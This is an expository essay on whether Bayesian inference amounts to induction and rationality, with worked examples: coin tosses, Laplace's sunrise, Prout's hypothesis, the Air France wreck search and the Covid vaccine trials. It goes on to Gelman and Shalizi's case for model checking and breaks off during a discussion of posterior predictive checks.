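# Whether Bayesian inference is the same thing as induction and rationality

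## What Bayesian inference, induction and rationality mean

Bayesian inference is a way of reasoning from evidence with probabilities. A person starts with a probability for each hypothesis, works out how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence, and combines the two into a new probability for each hypothesis. The method is named after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the subject was published posthumously in 1763. Induction, a much older idea, is inference from what people have observed to what they have not, as when someone who has eaten bread many times expects the next loaf to nourish them. Rationality, in this debate, mostly means believing things as firmly as one ought to, given one's evidence.

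Many philosophers and statisticians think that Bayesian inference, induction and rationality are the same thing. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, the statisticians Gelman and Shalizi (2011) describe a substantial school that "identifies Bayesian inference with inductive inference and even rationality as such", and argue that the school is wrong. Both sides accept Bayes' theorem, which is elementary mathematics, but they disagree about whether the theorem, with a rule for using it, covers everything that good reasoning from evidence involves.

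The answer matters to working scientists. If everything worth learning from data is in the final probabilities of the hypotheses, a scientist who then asks whether any hypothesis fits the data is wasting her time or, worse, being incoherent. Gelman and Shalizi report that they have more than once met Bayesian statisticians who had no interest in checking the fit of their models because they considered a Bayesian model subjective by definition, and so not something one can or should test.

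### The probability calculus and Bayes' theorem

Belief comes in degrees. Most people are more confident that they will be alive next week than that it will be sunny next week. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1, so that someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The probability calculus, which the Soviet mathematician A. N. Kolmogorov put into its standard form in 1933, starts from three axioms:

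1. No proposition has a probability below 0.
2. A proposition that is true in every possibility has probability 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus the probability of B.

The rest of the elementary theory follows, including the rule that the probabilities of a proposition and its negation sum to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain therefore breaks the axioms. (Mathematicians usually extend the third axiom to infinite lists of propositions, but some leading Bayesians reject this extension.) Probabilism is the norm that a person's credences at any one time must obey the axioms, and credences that do so are called coherent. Philosophers have offered several proofs that incoherent credences are defective, for instance because they expose a person to a set of bets that is sure to lose money overall.

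Bayes' theorem concerns conditional probability. The probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E, written P(H | E), is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of E:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is not zero.

By the same definition, P(H and E) equals P(E | H) × P(H). Putting that into the first formula gives the theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

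Here P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data. P(E) is the sum of prior times likelihood over every hypothesis on the list.

The theorem relates probabilities that a person has at a single moment, so someone could accept it today and believe anything at all tomorrow without contradicting it. Learning is covered by a second norm, conditionalization, under which a person who learns E, and nothing more, should make their new credence in H equal to their old credence in H given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks this into two steps. The person drops to zero the credence of every possibility that E rules out, then scales up the remaining credences by a common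 factor until they sum to 1. Using a common factor has some intuitive appeal, because if E is true in two possibilities, E alone is no reason to favour either, so a person who was twice as confident in one as in the other should stay that way. Most Bayesians treat probabilism and conditionalization as the core of their view, and some add further norms.

### A coin and a sunrise

Suppose a coin is either fair or biased so that it lands heads 80% of the time, and a gambler has no more reason to expect one than the other. She gives each hypothesis a prior probability of 0.5, then tosses the coin ten times and gets eight heads. Eight heads and two tails can come up in 45 different orders. If the coin is fair, each order has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, and the total for all 45 is about 0.044. If the coin is biased, each order has a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2², and the total is about 0.302.

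| | Fair coin | Biased coin (80% heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood of 8 heads in 10 tosses | 0.044 | 0.302 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.022 | 0.151 |
| Posterior | 0.13 | 0.87 |

Dividing each product by the sum of the two gives the posteriors, and by conditionalization the gambler should now be about 87% confident that the coin is biased. She can also use the posteriors to predict the next toss. Her credence in heads is 0.87 × 0.8 + 0.13 × 0.5, or about 0.76.

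The data enter the calculation only through the likelihoods. Eight heads in ten tosses are about seven times as probable on the biased hypothesis as on the fair one. The gambler's posterior also depends on her prior. If she had taken the coin from a till and given bias a prior of only 1 in 100, the same ten tosses would have left her with a posterior of about 0.065. The calculation includes only two hypotheses, so no run of tosses can lead her to the conclusion that the coin lands heads 70% of the time.

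One way to lengthen the list is to consider every possible chance of success between 0 and 1. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace did this in the early nineteenth century, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), and gave all the values equal weight, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the chance of success on each trial is θ, and the trials are independent, then the probability of n successes in a row is θⁿ. Averaged over all values of θ from 0 to 1, that comes to 1/(n+1). The average probability of n+1 successes in a row is likewise 1/(n+2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the probability that the next trial will succeed, given that all n so far have done so:

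(n+1) / (n+2)

This is the rule of succession. In its more general form, which covers mixed records, the probability of success on the next trial after k successes in N trials is (k+1)/(N+2). *The Problem of Induction*, by the philosopher Henderson, gives the example of an urn from which 90 of 100 draws have been white. The probability that the next ball is white is then 91/102, or about 0.89.

Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He took recorded history to go back five thousand years, or 1,826,213 days, with a sunrise on every one, and put the odds of the sun rising tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. He immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands the regularities behind days and seasons and sees that nothing can now interrupt them. He also held that induction and analogy, the chief means of finding out the truth, rest on probabilities, so that "the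 entire system of human knowledge is connected with the theory" of probability. This view resembles the later claim that Bayesian inference is the same thing as induction and rationality.

### Hume's problem

In 1739, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked why anyone should expect the next loaf of bread to nourish just because past loaves have. He put the question more briefly in 1748, in a section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* titled *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*. Hume argued that this expectation depends on supposing that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. He then asked what argument could support that supposition, and he recognised only two kinds of argument.

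Demonstrative reasoning, such as a proof in geometry, establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction. It can't show that the future will be like the past, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. "The sun will not rise tomorrow" is intelligible. What Hume called probable reasoning draws on experience. But every argument from experience assumes that the future will be like the past, so using one to justify that assumption is "going in a circle". For example, expecting induction to keep working because it has always worked is itself an induction.

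Hume wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience, and he did not conclude that people should stop making inductive inferences. He attributed the habit of expecting like effects from like causes to custom. Scholars disagree about whether he meant to show that inductive inferences have no justification at all, or only that reasoning does not produce them. Most later readers have read him in the first, sceptical way, and philosophers still work on that problem.

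Hume noticed that people draw a firm conclusion from a hundred uniform cases that they would not draw from one, although each of the hundred is just like the single case, and he said that he could not find or imagine the reasoning that would explain the difference. The rule of succession seems to supply that reasoning. It gives the next case a probability of 2/3 after one success and 101/102 after a hundred. Henderson mentions that Bayes may have written his essay in reply to Hume's *Enquiry*. The rule also seems to avoid the demonstrative half of Hume's dilemma, since Hume showed only that no proof can make the next loaf certain to nourish, and the rule makes it merely probable. But the rule assumes a uniform prior and a world that behaves like repeated draws from one urn. Much of the modern argument over priors is about whether anyone is entitled to those assumptions before looking at the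 world.

### Testing and error rates

The hypothetico-deductive method tests hypotheses without first assigning them probabilities. A scientist proposes a hypothesis, deduces what she should observe if it is true, and then checks whether she observes it. For example, Einstein's general theory of relativity entails that the sun bends starlight, and in 1919 Arthur Eddington's expeditions photographed an eclipse to test this. A failed prediction shows that at least one of the premises is false, but a successful one doesn't prove the hypothesis, since a false hypothesis can have true consequences. Bayesians add that a successful prediction confirms the hypothesis, meaning that it raises the hypothesis's probability. Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper deny this and say only that the hypothesis has survived a test. Gelman and Shalizi use Bayesian models inside a hypothetico-deductive scheme,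 so the method and the mathematics are compatible.

Frequentist statistics, the "classical" kind that fills most introductory textbooks, reserves the word probability for how often things happen in repeated trials. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* illustrates the difference with a coin that has either two heads or two tails, but you do not know which. Saying that the probability of heads is 1/2 describes your evidence, whereas a frequentist would describe the coin and say that the probability is either 0 or 1, but you cannot tell which. For frequentists, a hypothesis is likewise true or false and has no probability of its own, so they attach probabilities to methods and ask how often a method would lead its users into error. For example, the rule "declare the coin biased if ten tosses give eight or more heads" gives a false alarm about 5.5% of the time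 when applied to fair coins, and misses the bias in about 32% of cases when applied to coins that land heads 80% of the time. These error rates do not depend on the gambler's prior, which frequentists consider the great merit of their approach. Bayesians reply that she wanted to know the probability that this particular coin is fair, which she put at 0.13 and which neither error rate provides.

### Three theses

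It is easy to slide from "Bayesian statistics works" to "Bayesian statistics is what reasoning is". Three theses need separating.

- The usefulness thesis: Bayesian methods are good tools for analysing data.
- The induction claim: good inductive inference is Bayesian updating and nothing else.
- The rationality claim: rational belief is belief that satisfies the Bayesian norms, probabilism and conditionalization at the least.

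The claim that Bayesian inference is the same thing as induction and rationality combines the induction claim and the rationality claim. The claim that Bayesian inference is useful is much weaker than either, and one can accept it while rejecting both, as Gelman and Shalizi do. They build Bayesian models for a living but think most of the standard philosophy of Bayesian inference is mistaken, and they point out that a method can be useful even if its usual justification is wrong.

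The induction claim and the rationality claim are about how people ought to reason, so an experiment in which volunteers misjudge probabilities does not refute them, just as students' wrong sums do not refute arithmetic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist John Maynard Keynes made the same distinction in 1921. His theory concerned the degree of belief that is rational in given conditions, regardless of what particular people happen to believe. Facts about people can still matter, though. If nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, then a norm that no human being could satisfy is open to objection, and probabilism in its usual form is very demanding. For example, it requires a credence of exactly 1 in every truth of logic, including those that nobody has yet worked out.

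Someone could accept the rationality claim and reject the induction claim. She might think that rationality requires only coherence and conditionalization of belief, but that a perfectly coherent person can still be very bad at learning about the world because he started from a foolish prior or never thought of the right hypothesis. Good induction would then require more than rationality in this sense. Someone else could hold that scientists update as Bayes' theorem directs whenever they weigh evidence well, but deny that rational belief in general has to be Bayesian. For example, a mathematician who is unsure of a true but unproved theorem breaks the probability axioms in their usual form, yet few people would call her irrational.

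Bayesians disagree about how much the norms should include. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians hold that the available information determines the right prior or narrowly limits it. They often rely on a principle of indifference, under which one spreads credence evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. An objective Bayesian who accepts this principle would call equal priors correct for the gambler with no information about her coin, while a subjective Bayesian would call them one of many permissible opinions.

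The induction claim means different things for subjective and objective Bayesians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a hundred black ravens to show that probabilism and conditionalization do not settle whether someone who has seen them should become more confident that the next raven will be black. Someone who thought of ravens as a pack of cards, in which every black card drawn leaves fewer behind, could coherently become less confident. A subjective Bayesian who accepts the induction claim must either count that person's updating as good induction or explain what is wrong with it without appealing to a norm on priors. An objective Bayesian can call the prior unreasonable, but must then argue for the norm that excludes it.

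## The view that Bayesian reasoning is induction and rationality

Members of this school agree that the laws of probability govern uncertain belief as deductive logic governs certain belief, but they otherwise differ more than their critics tend to acknowledge. Frank Ramsey, whose work started the modern version of the view, rejected the claim that Bayesian reasoning is induction. Colin Howson, who wrote the view's classic defence, declined to say anything about rationality.

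### From Ramsey to Jaynes

Laplace and his followers assumed that degrees of certainty behave like mathematical probabilities. In the 1920s, Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Rome each asked why this should be so. They independently reached the same answer, that someone whose degrees of belief break the probability axioms judges uncertainty inconsistently. *A Logic of Induction* (Howson 1997) describes this answer as a revolution. Both knew the argument about bets that are sure to lose money.

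In *Truth and Probability* (1926), Ramsey called the laws of probability "laws of consistency" for partial beliefs. But he put probability in what he called the lesser logic, which keeps a person's beliefs from contradicting one another, and induction in the larger logic, or logic of discovery, which is about getting beliefs to agree with the facts. De Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, points out that Ramsey considered conditionalization as a candidate for the larger logic and rejected it. Conditionalization yields justified beliefs only from justified starting beliefs, and Ramsey thought it meaningless to ask whether the starting beliefs were justified. He judged inductive habits by whether they tend to lead people to true opinions. So he thought being reasonable required more than coherence.

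De Finetti gave coherence a larger role. In *On the Probability Concept* (1933), he ranked judging by probability as the most constantly useful of our logical faculties. He denied that probabilities exist in the world. In his view, a coin has no chance of heads to discover, and people only have expectations about it. Suppose a gambler thinks the order of the tosses makes no difference, so she considers two heads followed by a tail just as probable as a tail followed by two heads. De Finetti proved that her forecasts will move towards the observed frequency of heads as the record grows, unless she ruled out that frequency at the start. On his account, learning from experience is nothing more than this, and it rests on her opinion about order without assuming that nature is uniform.

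The American statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 derived the probability axioms from rules for consistent preference, was more guarded about induction. De Canson quotes him as saying that the Bayesian theory contains "a model of how opinion is modified in the light of experience", which "some might call induction". Elsewhere Savage described the riddle of induction as the question of what rational basis we have for any belief about the unobserved, a question that a model of how opinions change doesn't answer.

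The physicist E. T. Jaynes came closest to holding that Bayesian inference is the same thing as both induction and rationality. He presented probability theory as an extension of logic to cases with incomplete information, and he derived its rules from a few requirements that any consistent reasoner should meet. He was an objective Bayesian. When the information leaves several distributions open, he recommended the one with maximum entropy, roughly the most spread-out distribution that fits what one knows. Howson objects that Jaynes's rules depend on an arbitrary choice about which restatements of a problem count as the same problem. In *All About That Bayes* (2026), a discussion among software engineering researchers, one participant still cites the derivation as the reason Bayesian inference is "that fundamental".

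Howson and Peter Urbach brought the subjective version into the philosophy of science with their textbook *Scientific Reasoning*, first published in 1989. They came very close to the induction claim, arguing that when scientists weigh hypotheses against evidence well, their reasoning follows the probability calculus, and that scientists need no other rules for this.

### Howson's argument

Howson (2000), in *Hume's Problem*, defends induction but agrees with Hume that no sound argument leads from observations alone to a conclusion about the unobserved. Such an argument also needs an assumption that gives some of the possibilities that fit the observations more weight than others. For example, every emerald examined so far has been green. This fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green if examined before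 a certain future date and blue otherwise. Both hypotheses make the observations equally probable, so by Bayes' theorem the observations don't change the ratio between the probabilities of the two hypotheses. Anyone who now thinks "green" more probable than "grue" must have thought so before looking at any emeralds.

Howson wants to treat induction like deductive logic, so that soundness belongs to the inference and not to the conclusion. The argument "All fish can fly, and a trout is a fish, so a trout can fly" is valid even though its conclusion is false. Ramsey had remarked that formal logic "does not criticise premisses". The philosopher Ian Hacking, whom de Canson also quotes, had the Bayesian reply to Hume in a similar way, saying that what matters is whether we modify our opinions reasonably, not whether the opinions themselves are rational.

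For this to work, probability must actually be a logic. Howson takes a person's credences to be the betting rates she considers fair. He calls a set of rates consistent if she could extend it to every other proposition without arriving at two different fair rates for the same one. He proves that the rates are consistent exactly when they obey the probability axioms, including the extension to infinite lists. A theorem of the same form in deductive logic matches consistency with a set of formal rules. Howson concludes that the axioms are complete, and that adding a principle for picking the right prior, such as indifference or maximum entropy, goes beyond logic.

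In an inductive inference, then, the priors are premises and the posteriors are conclusions. Howson rejects philosophers' usual definition of induction as ampliative, meaning that the conclusion goes beyond what the premises contain. "You must put synthetic judgements in to get synthetic judgements out", he writes, where a synthetic judgement is one about how the world happens to be. The gambler who saw eight heads in ten tosses ended up 87% confident of bias, and her starting credences and the tosses had already committed her to that figure. Howson accepts the objection that her priors were unjustified, and says that no logic could have justified them.

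The evidence that a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 is overwhelming, but someone with strange enough priors could look at all of it and still coherently doubt that there was a bomb. Howson concedes that the Bayesian theory gives no grounds for calling this person irrational, and suggests that most of us would call him mad instead. Many readers will take the example as a reason to think that good induction requires more than coherence.

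Howson's position is also narrower than the claim that Bayesian reasoning is induction and rationality. He describes *Hume's Problem* as a book "about logic, not about rationality". He rejects conditionalization as a general rule, holding that it is valid only when learning E leaves a person's other credences given E unchanged. De Canson goes further than Howson by rebuilding his account with conditionalization at its centre, and argues that the rebuilt account fails by its own standards.

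### What the view explains

Howson argues that Bayesian logic is useful to scientists even though it does not determine what anyone should believe about the world. It explains why some familiar habits of scientific reasoning are sound, given the sort of priors that scientists usually have.

The simplest case is a successful prediction. If H entails E, then "H and E" is true exactly when H is true, so P(H and E) equals P(H), and the definition of conditional probability becomes:

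P(H | E) = P(H) / P(E)

As long as P(H) is above 0 and P(E) is between 0 and 1, dividing P(H) by P(E) raises the probability of H. Learning E eliminates the possibilities in which E is false. H was false in all of them, so it has a larger share of the possibilities that remain.

Popper and David Miller denied that this is inductive support. H is equivalent to the combination of "H or E" and "H or not-E". Learning E proves "H or E", but it can only lower the probability of "H or not-E", which they took to be everything in H that goes beyond E. Howson replies that they misidentified what goes beyond E. General relativity entails that starlight bends near the sun and also that light reddens as it climbs away from a massive body. The reddening goes beyond the bending, yet it does not follow from "general relativity is true or starlight does not bend". A physicist who learns about the bending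 can coherently become more confident of the reddening. Evidence can therefore support predictions it does not entail, although how much it supports them depends on the physicist's priors.

The same formula explains why a surprising prediction, if it comes true, confirms a theory more than a safe one does, since dividing by a smaller P(E) gives a larger result. General relativity entails that light grazing the sun bends by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the figure from Newton's theory. Suppose a physicist in 1919 gave general relativity a prior of 0.1, and thought there was a 5% chance of a result near 1.75 if the theory was false. Her P(E) was 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.145, and Eddington's result that year would have raised her credence to about 0.69. General relativity also entails that a dropped stone falls, but she was already practically certain of that, so dropping a stone would have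 left her credence at about 0.1.

This creates a difficulty about evidence that people already have. If the physicist is certain of E beforehand, P(E) is 1 and E can't confirm anything. But physicists counted the slow drift of Mercury's orbit as excellent evidence for general relativity, although astronomers had known about it for more than fifty years. Howson says the physicist should assess the drift against everything else she knows. If she gives Einstein's and Newton's theories equal priors, and the drift has a likelihood of 1 under Einstein's and 1/100 under Newton's, the probability of Einstein's theory rises to about 99%. That seems the right sort of answer, but nobody in 1915 had those credences, which is a difficulty for a theory about people's degrees of belief.

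Varied evidence counts for more because the second of two results multiplies the probability of H by 1/P(E₂ | E₁). Suppose the physicist whose credence is 0.69 hears that colleagues have remeasured the same photographic plates and got the same answer. She thought this 90% likely even if the theory was false, so her credence rises only to 0.71. If she hears instead that astronomers have found the predicted reddening in starlight, which she thought only 20% likely if the theory was false, it rises to 0.92. Repeating an experiment is still worthwhile at first, because it helps rule out a fluke or a faulty instrument.

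John Stuart Mill asked why one instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion, while in other cases thousands of instances give very little support. He said that whoever could answer this had solved the problem of induction. Howson answers that one careful measurement of copper's conductivity is enough because the experimenter has left no plausible alternative explanation of the result. After a long run of white swans, it remains quite plausible that the observers were looking in the wrong places. Howson explains the difference but takes the judgements of plausibility as given.

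Falsification is a limiting case of Bayesian updating. If H rules out E, the likelihood P(E | H) is 0, and observing E reduces the posterior to 0. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, illustrates this with the sunrise. Laplace's uniform prior gives zero probability to the hypothesis that the sun always rises, because that hypothesis is a single point on a continuous scale. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed putting half of the prior on that point. After n sunrises, the probability that the sun always rises is then (n+1)/(n+2), which approaches 1 but never reaches it, while a single failure would reduce it to 0. This is Popper's asymmetry between verifying a law and refuting it, although Costa admits that the data do not determine the choice of one half.

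A hypothesis rarely rules anything out by itself. Scientists need auxiliary assumptions, for example about their instruments, to derive a prediction, and if the prediction fails, they can't tell from the failure alone which premise is false. The physicist Pierre Duhem drew attention to this problem, and Jon Dorling proposed a Bayesian treatment of it in 1979. Howson and Urbach applied Dorling's treatment to William Prout's 1815 hypothesis that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine's atomic weight as 35.83. Suppose a chemist has a credence of 0.9 in Prout's hypothesis (H) and 0.6 in the accuracy of the measurements and the purity of the samples (A), and treats the two as independent.

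| | Prior | Likelihood of 35.83 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and A both true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H true, A false | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 | 0.88 |
| H false, A true | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.07 |
| H and A both false | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.05 |

The chemist in the table lowers his credence in Prout's hypothesis from 0.9 to 0.88 and his credence in the measurements from 0.6 to 0.07. He would keep the hypothesis and blame the measurements, as Prout's supporters did. A colleague who used the same likelihoods but started with 0.6 for the hypothesis and 0.9 for the measurements would end with 0.23 and 0.69, and both chemists would be coherent. The measurements were in fact roughly right, so the first chemist mostly blamed the wrong thing. Natural chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes with weights near 35 and 37. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has mocked this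 sort of exercise as "Dorling's Homework Problem".

Howson also argues that nobody can do without priors. Suppose a test for a disease never gives a positive result for a healthy person and misses only 5% of sick people. In a population of 100,000 where 999 people in every 1,000 are sick, all 100 healthy people test negative, but so do 4,995 sick people. About 98% of the people who test negative have the disease, although both of the test's error rates are low. Howson concludes that error rates do not show whether a hypothesis is true. But a frequentist can also use Bayes' theorem here, since the proportion of sick people is a real frequency. Bayesians and frequentists disagree about hypotheses such as general relativity, because there is no population of universes in which the theory is true in a known proportion.

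### Recent defences

Following Jaynes, Costa thinks Hume's problem dissolves once people stop asking for certainty from induction. He asks which assignment of plausibility is most consistent with what we know, rather than why the future should resemble the past. He contrasts this with a recent non-Bayesian proposal in which an unbroken run of sunrises gives full "confidence" that the sun will always rise, and one failure cancels it. Costa calls that a rule for when to act as if a law were true, and says it gives no reason to believe the law. However, his question assumes that one assignment is the most consistent. The axioms don't rank coherent assignments, as the two chemists show, so Costa needs something like Jaynes's extra rules for choosing priors.

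Hart and Franks (2026) wrote *Rethinking the Scientific Method* for working scientists. They think scientists often disagree about evidence because some look for confirmation and others for refutation, and they present both as special cases of updating over a finite list of hypotheses. They advise scientists to ask whether a hypothesis makes different predictions from its competitors, instead of whether it is falsifiable. This seems like good advice, and they recommend it even to people who never calculate a posterior. They also say that scientists can revise the list of hypotheses. But conditionalization only redistributes probability among hypotheses already on the list, so adding a new one takes some other kind of reasoning. Their defence of the claim that Bayesian reasoning is induction therefore leaves out an important part of what scientists do.

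In *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, Hartmann (2024) thinks Bayesianism should be judged like any other scientific theory, by what it achieves. He borrows his standard from Imre Lakatos, who taught Howson and Urbach. Lakatos asked whether a research programme keeps solving interesting new problems or only problems of its own making. He thought probabilistic accounts of science were failing this test, but Hartmann thinks they now pass it.

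His main example concerns string theory. Physicists have looked hard for an alternative and have not found one, and some of them count this in the theory's favour, although the theory does not predict it. Hartmann and two colleagues modelled the argument by adding an unknown quantity, the number of theories that would work equally well. The fewer such theories there are, the more likely it is that a search for an alternative fails and that the theory in hand is true. Someone who is unsure of the number and learns that the search failed should therefore become more confident in the theory. The proof needs only weak assumptions, but it doesn't establish how much more confident she should be. In this case, the Bayesian account does let philosophers study an argument that physicists use, whereas Popper's method excludes this kind of evidence.

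Hartmann defers the hard problem of a person who learns something she had never considered and so had given no prior. He also allows that some of the difficulties, such as representing complete ignorance, may point to "a better theory beyond Bayesianism". This is hard to reconcile with the view that Bayesian inference is the same thing as rationality.

### Strong Bayesianism online

A more sweeping version of the view developed around LessWrong, an online forum about rationality that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Richard Ngo, who argued against it on the forum in 2020, called it "strong Bayesianism" and described it as the position that Bayesian reasoning defines an ideal of rationality by which to understand less capable reasoners. Yudkowsky had argued in a 2008 essay, *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, that any mind that reliably reaches true beliefs must be doing something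 at least roughly Bayesian, even if its methods don't look Bayesian from outside. He treats exact Bayesian calculation as the standard that practical methods approximate, and does not expect people to carry it out.

Yudkowsky also thinks this standard can overrule ordinary scientific method. In another essay from 2008, *The Dilemma: Science or Bayes?*, he used the example of quantum mechanics. He took the many-worlds interpretation and the traditional view, on which observation collapses the wave function, to predict the same result for every experiment anyone could then perform. A traditional scientist would therefore wait for a test that could distinguish them. Yudkowsky held that a Bayesian should already prefer many worlds because it is simpler. On Howson's account, that preference would come entirely from a prior in favour of simpler theories, which the probability axioms neither require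 nor forbid.

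## What the success of Bayesian statistics supports

Bayesian statistics was once a minority pursuit. Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Rejoinder to discussion of 'Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics'*, recall that when they began their training, the word "Bayesian" suggested "membership in an obscure cult". By 2013 people often used the word casually to mean "rational". Many take the growth of Bayesian statistics as evidence for Bayesian philosophy, arguing that the methods spread because they work, and that they work because good reasoning from evidence consists of Bayesian updating.

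### The argument from success

On 1 June 2009, an Air France airliner flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. Search teams looked for the wreck for much of the next two years without finding it. The French investigators then commissioned a Bayesian analysis, which Lawrence Stone and colleagues described in 2014. The analysts began with a prior for the wreck's position, based on the plane's last known location, the distances that aircraft had travelled in earlier accidents, and the drift of floating debris. They then conditionalized on the failed searches. For example, if an area has a probability of 0.4 of containing the wreck, and a search with a 90% chance of finding a wreck there finds nothing, that probability drops to about 0.06. In April 2011, a ship guided by the resulting map found the wreck in about a week. The analysts had allowed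 for the possibility that the plane's acoustic beacons had failed, which mattered because searchers had listened for them near the wreck in 2009 and heard nothing.

The 2020 trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine also had a Bayesian primary analysis. The companies' statisticians used a prior centred on an efficacy of 30% and gave it less weight than two cases of Covid. Among more than 36,000 volunteers with no sign of earlier infection, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill. The estimated efficacy was 95%, with a 95% probability that it lay between 90.3% and 97.6%. The trial's criterion for success was an efficacy above 30%, and the posterior probability of this was more than 0.9999.

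Drug regulators have become more open to Bayesian methods since then. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published nonbinding draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), on using them for the main analysis of trials meant to show that a drug is safe and effective. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a draft international guideline on adaptive trials, whose design can change as results come in, also highlights the benefits of Bayesian methods.

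*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) says that the FDA allows Bayesian methods but requires companies to state their criteria for success, justify their priors, and work out the design's operating characteristics in advance, often by simulation. Operating characteristics include the chance that the trial would declare a useless drug effective, which is a frequentist error rate. The FDA would have no reason to ask for this if it thought the posterior contained everything worth knowing. Its older *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* also has a section on model checking. The FDA's position therefore supports the usefulness thesis, that Bayesian methods are good tools, but not the induction claim.

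Methods that compute no probabilities of hypotheses have been just as successful. Moderna tested a very similar vaccine in the same year with a frequentist analysis. There were 11 cases in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group, and the estimated efficacy was 94.1%. Applying Pfizer's Bayesian calculation to Moderna's counts also gives about 94%. Physicists at CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 because they had found an excess of events so large that chance would produce one at least as large only about once in 3.5 million repetitions if the particle did not exist. They did not need to calculate the probability that it existed. If the Pfizer trial were evidence for the Bayesian philosophy, the Moderna trial and the Higgs discovery would be equally good evidence for the frequentist one.

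Bayesians should accept this by their own standards. Under Bayes' theorem, the success of Bayesian methods confirms the induction claim only if that success is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. But we would expect the same success if Bayesian methods were just good tools among others, so it hardly favours the induction claim over that view.

A defender could reply that the other methods work because they approximate Bayesian ones. Gelman (2011), in *Induction and Deduction in Bayesian Data Analysis*, agrees that a statistician can usually recast a non-Bayesian procedure as an approximate Bayesian inference under a suitable model. But a statistician can also treat any Bayesian method as a classical procedure and study its error rates, so a frequentist could equally claim the Bayesian successes. Gelman thinks progress is uneven, with Bayesian methods ahead in some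 areas and other methods ahead elsewhere, so a purist of either kind will always be missing some of the best current techniques.

The search for the airliner is a better case for the Bayesians than the vaccine trial. The crash happened only once, the information came from very different sources, and the earlier, non-Bayesian searches had failed. But the analysts knew that the wreck lay somewhere on the sea floor within about 40 nautical miles of the last known position, so their list of hypotheses was complete before they started. Scientists can rarely be sure that the true theory is on their list.

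Gelman also offers an explanation for why the success of Bayesian statistics leads people to keep the inductive philosophy. People who compare models by their posterior probabilities sometimes get nonsensical results and then change the models. They are checking their models informally, but people credit the philosophy with what the checking achieves. If he is right, the success of Bayesian statistics depends partly on model checking, which the philosophy leaves out.

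### Building, checking and expanding a model

Gelman and Shalizi describe data analysis as a cycle. The statistician builds a model, which consists of a likelihood and a prior, from a mix of scientific knowledge, guesswork, convention and mathematical convenience. She fits it by computing the posterior for its unknown quantities, called parameters. She then checks whether data simulated from the fitted model look like the real data, whether the model agrees with data she did not use to fit it, and whether what it treats as random noise contains a pattern. If she finds a problem, she expands or replaces the model and starts again. Gelman and Shalizi reject the view that the analysis is essentially finished once she has computed the posterior.

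Their main tool is the posterior predictive check. *The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021) traces it to work by Guttman in 1967 and Rubin in 1984. Let y be the observed data, θ the model's parameters, and y_rep a replicated data set of the same size as y. The distribution of replicated data under the fitted model is:

p(y_rep | y) = ∫ p(y_rep | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

In practice, the statistician draws a value of θ from the posterior, simulates a data set using that value, and repeats this thousands of times. She also chooses a test statistic T, a number that summarises some feature of the data that she cares about. If T rarely comes out as large in the simulated data as in the real data, the model fails to capture that feature. The proportion of simulations in which it does is called the posterior predictive p-value:

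Pr(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y)

Gelman describes a series of 20 results, 11000001111100000000, modelled as independent trials with the same unknown chance of a 1 and a uniform prior on that chance. The series switches between 0 and 1 only three times. Simulations from the fitted model average about three times as many switches, and the two-sided p-value is 0.03, so the assumption of independence looks doubtful. Gelman also describes a model of US congressional elections that made errors of more than 20% of the vote in 2.6% of races without an incumbent, when its own simulations predicted about 0.4%.

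A check can find a fault that the posterior does not show. The gambler's coin is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time. If 20 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, the probability of the sequence is 0.5²⁰ for the fair coin and 0.8¹⁰ × 0.2¹⁰ for the biased one, which is about 87 times smaller. Starting from equal priors, the gambler's credence that the coin is fair rises to about 0.99. But nobody watching would think these were ordinary tosses of a fair coin. The sequence switches 19 times, while 20 independent fair tosses switch 9.5 times on average. The probability that they switch 19 times is 0.5¹⁹, or about 2 in a million.

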